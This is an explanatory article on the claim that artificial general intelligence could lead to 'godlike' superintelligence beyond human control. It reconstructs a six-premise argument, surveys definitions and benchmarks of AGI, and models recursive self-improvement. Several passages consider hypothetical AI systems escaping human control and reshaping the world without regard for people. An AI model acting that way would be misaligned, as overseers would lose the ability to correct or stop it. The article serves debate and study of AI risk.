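# Godlike AI and whether artificial general intelligence leads to systems beyond human control

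## The claim and where it comes from

Some AI researchers and campaigners argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to AI systems that people could not control, and that humanity might not survive. By AGI they mean a computer system that matches people at intellectual tasks, which are those a person can do by thinking and using a computer. They expect such a system to keep improving until it surpasses the best experts and then humanity as a whole. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and three co-authors call this end point "godlike AI" in *The Compendium*, an online document they published in 2024.

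The claim now has a mass audience. In September 2026, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team backed him and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

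### How developers make AI models

A conventional program is a list of instructions that programmers write and can read. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the network's structure and the data, but they don't write the numbers themselves. A training algorithm sets them by changing them a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.

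A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) describes how developers usually "pre-train" the network on a very large body of text and then "fine-tune" it for a particular purpose, which takes much less time. A user can also steer the finished model with a prompt, a written description of the task, so a single model can add numbers, summarise a report and write a poem. More recently, developers have added long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, such as writing a computer program that passes its tests.

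Training also determines what a model will refuse to do. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), the technology investor Ian Hogarth compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The public version, which had received extra training, declined to explain how to get bigoted language past Twitter's filters, while the version without that training readily explained it. No programmer had written a rule about Twitter. "We don't really program them — we grow them," Hogarth wrote, and Leahy uses the same image.

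The image is only half right. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, points out that people have the complete code of an AI system, which they do not have for any brain, and that they can copy it exactly or halt it for as long as they like. Developers can therefore look up every number in a model, but they mostly cannot work out from those numbers how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

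### AGI, superintelligence and godlike AI

Writers use these three terms loosely. Genewein and colleagues use a working definition in which an AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single person, meaning it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Today's models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so the first system to meet this definition would far exceed the median human at many tasks.

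They set a far higher bar for superintelligence, which must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, does not count because it can do only one thing. Millions of copies of one model working in parallel could count as a single superintelligence.

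Some writers place AGI in the wide gap between a median person and ten thousand experts, as a system as good as an expert in every field at once. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* of *Keep the Future Human*, for example, Aguirre (2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself, at or beyond expert level.

Genewein and colleagues place all of this on one continuous scale. They use a measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of their co-authors, who define intelligence as an agent's average performance over every task a computer could pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. The top of the scale is "universal AI", a mathematical ideal that no real machine can compute but increasingly powerful machines could approach.

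Godlike AI has no comparable definition. The label refers to superintelligence so far ahead of people that they could neither understand nor resist it. "Godlike" describes the system's abilities relative to people's, though it can be misread to mean that the system could do anything. Genewein and colleagues explicitly state that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

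### From Good to the Compendium

The worry is roughly as old as the field. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

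His better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

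Good's abstract opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the claim as a warning against building it. He also guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry, and that now looks about right.

Others took a darker view, which Burden traces through the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 named the physical extinction of humanity as a possible outcome, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Mainstream thinkers were long wary of such ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it.

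Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, used the term "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He thought the acronym AGI was too weak for what it stood for. He described God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, that can transform the world around it and that "could be a force beyond our control or understanding". This gave the same name to a machine that can do what people do and a machine far beyond them. Hogarth noted that much of the dispute was about whether AGI would be godlike when it came or "merely 'human level'". The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, was dismissive of both possibilities and called dangerous God-like AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital.

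*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, again separates the two ideas and places them in a sequence, with AGI first, then superintelligence, then something best described as a god compared to humans. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that works on language models, and ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026. He is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI. Its *The Race to AGI* is a short version of the same argument, and its *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Leahy describes the same mechanism as Good but draws the opposite lesson from it. On the Modern CTO Podcast in September 2026, he discussed why an outright ban might be the safest path.

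### The six premises

Leahy and colleagues do not set their case out in numbered steps, but their own summary of *The Compendium* supports this reconstruction:

1. A system that can do every task a person can do on a computer is AGI.
2. AI development is on course to produce a system that can do them all.
3. Such a system can do AI research, so it would soon become superintelligence.
4. The ceiling on capability is high enough for superintelligence to become godlike beside people.
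5. People cannot control something that much more capable than they are.
6. It would reshape the world without regard for people, so human extinction is a serious risk.

Premise (1) is a definition, and the authors give two. Their opening sentence describes AGI as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans. Later they write that an AI able to do every computer task a human can do "will functionally be AGI". The argument needs the second definition, because the first puts AGI above human level from the start and so already assumes part of the climb in (3).

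Premises (2) and (3) are about capability, meaning what a system can do when someone gives it a task. To support (2), Leahy and colleagues argue that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence, so the only guide is the observation that AI keeps passing human benchmarks. They also hold that the pace of progress now depends on resources rather than new insights. ControlAI responds to sceptics that no scientific theory shows any component of intelligence to be beyond automation. That is a fair point, but without a theory, the forecast of continued progress is also an extrapolation.

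The prediction has held up well for an extrapolation. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list AI feats that included proving a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Premise (3) adds a claim about speed to Good's argument. Whether it holds depends partly on how AGI is defined. The median person cannot do AI research, so a system that only just met the DeepMind definition need not start an intelligence explosion. A system that could do every computer task any person can do might start one, because it could do the work of AI researchers. ControlAI expects the next stage to go quickly because software is cheaper and more efficient than brains.

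Besides AI that improves AI, Genewein and colleagues list three other routes to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, new approaches to AI, and large collectives of AI systems. If (3) is wrong about speed, superintelligence could still arrive by one of these three, presumably later and with more warning, and the remaining premises would still apply.

The argument starts to slide from capability to power at (4). Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, access and allies as well as capability. A highly capable system on a sealed computer has hardly any power. When ControlAI writes of abilities to shape matter and energy that would look godlike beside human engineering, it means power, or at least a system that somebody has given laboratories and factories.

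The word "godlike" causes a second difficulty. If it already means "beyond our control", as Hogarth's phrase suggests, then (5) is true by definition and the entire argument depends on (4). The two premises are separate only if (4) is the claim that there is a very large capability gap (the difference in capability between an AI system and the people meant to control it) and (5) is a further claim about what such a gap leads to.

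Premise (6) concerns the systems' goals. Leahy and colleagues expect systems that reshape the world out of indifference to people rather than malice. This assumes that the system is an agent, which chooses its own actions to pursue goals over many steps, and that its goals do not match what people want from it. Researchers call such a match alignment, and Leahy and colleagues think the field is nowhere near achieving it. Other versions of the argument state these assumptions explicitly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists goal-directed behaviour and wrong goals as separate claims. They deserve separate treatment because (6) can be false even if all the earlier premises are true. A machine that nobody could control might still do what people would have wanted, which is roughly what Good was hoping for in 1959.

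The remaining premise, (5), is about power, specifically the loss of control. Control here means people's lasting ability to direct, correct, limit and stop a system, whatever its aims. The main objection to the argument is that a vast capability gap (4) need not lead to a loss of control (5). Good left room for this objection in 1965, since a docile ultraintelligent machine would be far more capable than its makers but still under their control.

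A reader made the case more bluntly when Leahy and colleagues posted their summary on the online forum LessWrong. The reader wrote that small groups of ordinary people run nation-states, and that most armies that could overthrow their governments do not. The reader added that a tiny man can control a giant machine if he sits in the cockpit, and that it was "not at all obvious that a powerful AI would lack such a cockpit". Another reader answered that more powerful entities always control weaker ones, and that anyone who thinks they see an exception has probably misjudged who holds the power. That may be true of power, but (4) describes a gap in capability, which becomes a gap in power only if the system also gains the resources, access and allies it needs to use that capability.

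## What counts as matching people at intellectual tasks

Premise (1) defines AGI as a system that can do every task a person can do on a computer, and premise (2) is a forecast that AI development will produce one. The forecast's plausibility depends on which person the system has to match and what counts as a task.

### The case that nothing else is needed

The definition that Leahy and colleagues use does not mention understanding, consciousness or any other inner quality. Researchers with quite different views of the danger also leave these out. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind and concluded that a good one concerns capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think as people do or feel anything. Their reasoning is partly practical, since scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness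 in a machine but can easily check whether it has fixed a bug. An argument about losing control has a better reason to leave out inner qualities, because a machine that designs a weapon has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

ControlAI next argues that no theory identifies an ingredient of intelligence that machines lack. Legg and Hutter lend this some support in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying psychologists' definitions, they treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they allow that quite different capacities, including some that people don't have, could produce the same effect. A sceptic who thinks machines lack something essential should therefore be able to name a task that they will fail because they lack it. The list of such tasks keeps getting shorter, which is the evidence for premise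 (2).

A high test score does not guarantee that a system can do the tasks the test is meant to represent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, and not intelligence. Similarly, a student who has memorised ten years of past papers will do well on familiar exam questions but may be unable to answer new ones. It is therefore reasonable to judge a system by what it does, provided this includes problems that nobody prepared it for. The definition of AGI should not include how a system works, but how it works is still evidence about how it will behave on untested tasks.

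### A list of tasks

Doing "all of the tasks a human can" on a computer can mean two things. If "a human" is one ordinary person, the system must be able to write emails, book a trip and learn to use a new spreadsheet. If "a human" is anyone at all, the system must also do the work of the best tax lawyers and cryptographers. Leahy and colleagues need something close to the second reading, because their AGI has to be able to do AI research. Aguirre accepts the consequence of this reading in Keep the Future Human, where he observes that no human has this type of intelligence, which belongs to a large collection of top experts combined.

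Morris and colleagues think nobody can write down every task that a general intelligence could do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A single task that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that the system falls short. Passing any number of tasks would not strictly prove that it matches people, though at some point its remaining failures would be too odd to matter. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent and still fail at many tasks.

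That sensible correction changes "every task" in premise (1) to "nearly every task". But the exceptions could include tasks that the later premises depend on. For example, a system that could do everything except AI research would meet the corrected definition but would not start an intelligence explosion.

### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is generality: a system is either narrow or general. The other side is performance, which they grade against people who have the skill in question:

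- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was general but only "emerging", because it wrote decent short essays but was weak at most other things. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the level closest to what earlier writers had in mind.

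Competent AGI is a much higher bar than the median human, because it is defined by comparison with a "skilled adult", although Genewein and colleagues equate it with their own bar, the median human. The median human cannot program at all, so an AI could match that person and still be far worse than the median skilled programmer. A Competent AGI would be a passable programmer, accountant and translator at once. It might also be a passable AI researcher, but the definition covers only "most tasks" and so does not require this.

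Once performance is graded in levels, the forecast in premise (2) depends on which level is meant. One can be confident that AI will reach Competent but doubt that it will reach Exceptional. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from the grid because the people who deploy a very capable system can still choose to use it as a tool. A system could therefore match people at intellectual tasks without being an agent in the sense that premise (6) requires.

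### A profile of abilities

Psychologists have spent over a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, put that work to use. Their AGI is an AI as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and they break this down into ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern IQ tests draw. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models as follows:

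| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

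The total more than doubled in about two years, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Memory storage covers things that any colleague can do, such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend or sticking to a format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limits it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes simple averages and proposes scoring that rewards balance. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

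*The Compendium* and this paper share a co-author, Gabriel Alfour, but a system could meet one definition and not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues measure what well-educated people can commonly do, and they explicitly say that their score does not predict automation. Full marks on all ten abilities would not make someone a tax lawyer. Under this definition, premise (2) means that developers will build the abilities AI still lacks to match a well-educated person, which is a much smaller claim than that AI will do everyone's work.

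DeepMind has since published its own list. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and monitoring of its own thinking. They propose giving the same tests to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of the adults the system beats on each faculty. So far they have profiled only imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are mostly missing.

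### Reward over all computable environments

All three approaches use people as the yardstick, but Legg and Hutter define intelligence without reference to people. They start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent works this out from the results and changes its guess.

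The formula for an agent's intelligence adds up its results over every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
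- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's "universal intelligence".

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million, so simple environments dominate the sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores poorly because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. A crude program that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

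The measure captures generality well, but we cannot use it to tell when a machine has matched people. No program can compute $K$, so the score can only be approximated, and nobody knows the human score. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter suspect that the human score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. On this definition, premise (2) can refer to progress towards higher scores but not to a known human level.

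Genewein and colleagues add that the formula rates a learner over its whole lifetime. It therefore properly applies to a network's design together with its training algorithm, not to the finished model, which has mostly stopped learning by the time people use it. This difference is serious for someone who wants to use the finished model for work.

### From tasks to a job

A research scientist who works entirely at a computer reads the literature, chooses a question, proposes a hypothesis, designs an analysis, writes the code, interprets the results, drafts the paper and answers the reviewers. If an AI system passed a separate test of each task at the level of a median scientist, could it do the whole job?

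A system that matches people on each task in a list may not match them on a whole project, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the system gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If nobody catches errors, the project succeeds about 37% of the time. If the system notices and repairs nine in ten of its own errors, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real errors are not independent and many are harmless. But the improvement depends mostly on noticing errors, a skill the list of tasks did not include.

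Each test comes with instructions, the right inputs and a way to mark the answer, because someone has already split the job into tasks. The tests therefore leave out parts of a working scientist's job, such as deciding without being asked that a dataset is not good enough, and remembering why six months later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a similar gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

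A defender of premise (1) can reasonably reply that running a research project for two years belongs on the list of intellectual tasks, because people do it by thinking and using a computer. A system that can do everything on the list can then do the job by definition. This reply keeps the definition intact but weakens the case for the forecast in premise (2), because the evidence for that forecast comes largely from tests on short, well-specified tasks and covers the longest tasks least. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests cannot replace end-to-end tests of real work.

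Learning on the job is probably the hardest part. A scientist is far more useful in her third year than in her first week. But a deep-learning model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* argues that this makes such models inherently poor at adapting. It gives the example of a model that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data contained no sofas.

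Developers work around the problem by letting a model read its own notes, search stored documents or keep an entire project in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A definition based on capabilities rules out the objection that notes are not real memory, because that objection is about process. It does allow the objection that notes stop working after some days, which can be tested. AI's conversion of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks is some evidence against that claim, but such a conversion is unusually easy for a long project because the old program shows what the new one should do.

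Another objection is that models cannot read tacit knowledge, the things that experienced people know but have never written down. But much tacit skill leaves traces in what people produce, and neural networks are rather good at learning it from examples. Language models write natural-sounding sentences, for instance, even though no one has ever written down a complete set of rules for doing so. The rest is local knowledge, such as which instrument drifts in the afternoon or which collaborator says "probably" when they mean no. People new to the lab also lack this knowledge and acquire it over time, so this part of the objection is again about whether a model can learn on the job.

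### Uneven ability and a vague target

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. AI systems follow this pattern much less reliably, and researchers describe their abilities as "jagged". In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the systems tested were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition. They were weakest in planning actions, working out what means will achieve an end, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The order was much the same across systems, which suggests that the gaps are not specific to one developer.

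A gap in an AI's abilities could stop it from doing the scientist's job, or it could be trivial if a human colleague can fill it. For the wider argument, a failure to reach AGI is not much reassurance, because a system with obvious weaknesses might still be very dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run a sophisticated cyberattack.

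Some critics deny that AGI is a coherent target. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so widely in education, culture and access to tools. People are not fully general either, since their skills suit a fairly narrow range of problems. On this account, "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies a related assumption, that all intelligences can be ranked along one line. Claims of exponential growth in intelligence depend on this assumption because they require a single scale for measuring it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment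 in time".

The critics are right that the term "AGI" is ambiguous. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 may have different systems in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several candidates, from doing most economically valuable work to automating the full pipeline of scientific research. But the six-premise argument can survive without the term. It could be restated using the claim that developers are on course to build a system that does the whole job of an AI researcher, which is coherent even though its boundaries are vague. Legg and Hutter's formula places every agent on a single scale, but it doesn't help much with the ranking problem because nobody can work out where each agent falls on that scale.

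### Where AI stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was producing large amounts of new mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and a single batch of hundreds of manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also found nearly a thousand security holes in Linux and drafted patches for them.

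Broader measures were rising too. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which finds that progress on many benchmarks has sped up in recent years and that models have come close to the maximum score on many of them. Premise (2) extrapolates this sort of trend. But a benchmark can't measure further progress once models reach the maximum score, and its scores don't reflect performance on tasks it leaves out. Researchers can extend the trend by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolation, though a single number hides how unevenly models perform across tasks.

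Several of these feats produced results that can be checked directly. A computer can check a proof in Lean line by line, and programmers can compare a converted program with the original. Much of a scientist's job, such as choosing a good question, can't be checked in the same way, so the feats are better evidence about hard tasks with a clear right answer than about whole jobs. They were also expensive to produce, but that does not count against a system under Morris and colleagues' definition, which is based on what a system can do, not on whether anyone could afford to deploy it.

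Of the four definitions, Competent AGI looks the closest to being met. Today's models beat the median skilled adult on many computer tasks. Nobody has shown whether they do so on most tasks, including learning new skills, and Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark that could settle it. The strict form of the task list is further off, because a single ordinary failure is enough to miss it.

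A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would not raise GPT-5's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which the test caps at the level of a well-educated adult. The points it lacked were in memory, vision and speed. In Legg and Hutter's sum, the proof is a success in one complex environment, which has very little weight. Yet a machine that can do such mathematics may greatly help to design its successor, whatever it scores for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself, and they allow that it could arrive before AGI.

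## From human level to far beyond it

According to premise (3), an AGI could do AI research, so it would soon become superintelligent. A developer could get from AGI to superintelligence by running the AGI faster and in more copies, or by having it design a better AI. Writers often treat these as the same. Only the second could cause an intelligence explosion, because each improved system can help make the next. But the number of copies alone might be enough to reach superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

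### Faster and in many copies

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that a digital system has over a brain, all of which grow with computing power:

- **Input and output:** today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed:** more computing power can shorten a chain of reasoning or let a system follow many chains at once.
- **Memory:** a system can keep far more in mind than a person, and existing models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
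- **Portability:** a system can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- **Copying:** a copy has everything the original has learned.
- **Shared learning:** copies can pass on their raw experience, while people have to compress theirs into words.

Perhaps the biggest difference between AI and human workers is that AI can be copied. A human tax lawyer takes years to qualify, but a law firm with one AI tax lawyer could have a thousand the same day if it had enough computers.

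Ten thousand experts working for ten years, roughly the low end of DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, would put in 100,000 person-years of work. To match that in one year, a developer would need 100,000 copies of an expert-level AGI running at human speed, or 10,000 copies at ten times human speed.

This only works if each copy is already an expert. Economists' usual models of research add up everyone's work, as if enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that these models imply some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, and a hundred thousand copies of a median person would presumably fall short in the same way.

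Faster thinking can also speed up a project only so much. If a tenth of the project's time is waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking makes it only ten times faster. Still, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They think the more important question is whether computing power can keep growing long enough to run them.

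### Effective compute

Researchers often combine progress in hardware and software into a single measure called "effective compute". A new algorithm that lets a computer do three times as much AI work has the same effect as owning three computers.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute per year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. The industry could then run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy it can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

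Investment cannot keep growing at that rate for ten years, because it would rise about 9,500-fold, from $100 billion a year to several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a forecast that leaves out investment growth. Better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a given AI task by three quarters each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

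The same arithmetic would apply to an AGI. If one year of its work cost $1 million at first, six years later the same money would buy about 4,000 years of work. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, and that the developer doesn't spend the savings on bigger models that cost more to run.

### Four pathways and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways to superintelligence: more computing, new methods, large groups of AGIs, and AI that improves AI. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods will not reach even AGI without additions such as learning on the job, but nobody can forecast a shift to entirely new methods. Progress on one pathway can help the others, and if making models larger stops improving results, developers have more reason to look for new methods.

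They also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress:

| Friction | Why progress might slow | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing | Revenue from AI, more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's approach cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
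| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI that chooses better experiments |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form their own | Learning from direct experience, large groups of systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably grade superhuman work | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

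Most of these barriers would affect some pathways more than others. A shortage of text, for example, matters less to a group of AGIs that have already finished training. The evaluation problem is broader. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a system's work, which is difficult when the system knows more than its examiners, except in fields where a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. They do not predict whether any of the seven will halt progress or only delay it.

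### A model of AI that improves AI

AI can improve AI without rewriting its own code. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, while its basic design stayed fixed. Genewein and colleagues therefore count better training data and a better division of labour as forms of recursive improvement, alongside better designs. The usual economic model describes all of these only roughly, but it shows when improvement speeds up and when it tapers off.

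Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$g_A = k\,L^{a} A^{-b}$$

- $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- $a$ measures how much extra labour helps. If $a = 1$, twice the labour doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $a$ is lower.
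- $b$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do all the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do it, $L$ is proportional to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing $L$ with $A$ in the formula gives

$$g_A \propto A^{a-b}$$

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if $a$ is greater than $b$, and falls if $a$ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio $r = a/b$, with 1 as the dividing line.

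Each time $A$ doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of $2^{a-b}$, so the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of $2^{b-a}$. If $a = 1$, then $b = 1/r$, and each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
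| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | About 2.4 years |

With $r = 1.4$, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even infinitely many would take only about 5.6 times as long as the first. In this example, efficiency would become infinite in under three years. No real quantity can become infinite, so something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, would have to slow progress before then. With $r = 0.7$, progress slows with every doubling but never stops.

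The intelligence explosion that Good thought was certain is therefore only one possible outcome. Even if a machine were able to design a better machine, the improvements could come more and more slowly.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ from past data. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year, $r$ is 1.4.

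Researchers have only rough figures for either rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of algorithmic progress that mostly fall between threefold and tenfold a year, and report that staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold. Threefold progress with 2.5-fold growth in staff would put $r$ at about 1.2. If research effort instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, the same progress would put $r$ at about 0.9. Tenfold progress would raise that to 1.9. So $r$ could be above or below 1, depending on which reasonable data are used.

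In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that $r$ could well be high enough for feedback to overcome diminishing returns once AI systems can do the whole job of AI research. In a follow-up on how big such an explosion would be, Davidson and Houlden guessed that it had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

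Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Better efficiency lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same computers, and better capability lets them do a larger share of the research tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both, because efficiency gains alone would leave many AI researchers waiting for people to do the tasks that AI cannot, and capability gains alone would spread the same few AI researchers over more and more tasks.

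He estimates $r$ separately for capability and efficiency, and both values have to exceed 1. His estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. Much of the uncertainty comes from the pace of efficiency progress. An explosion happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

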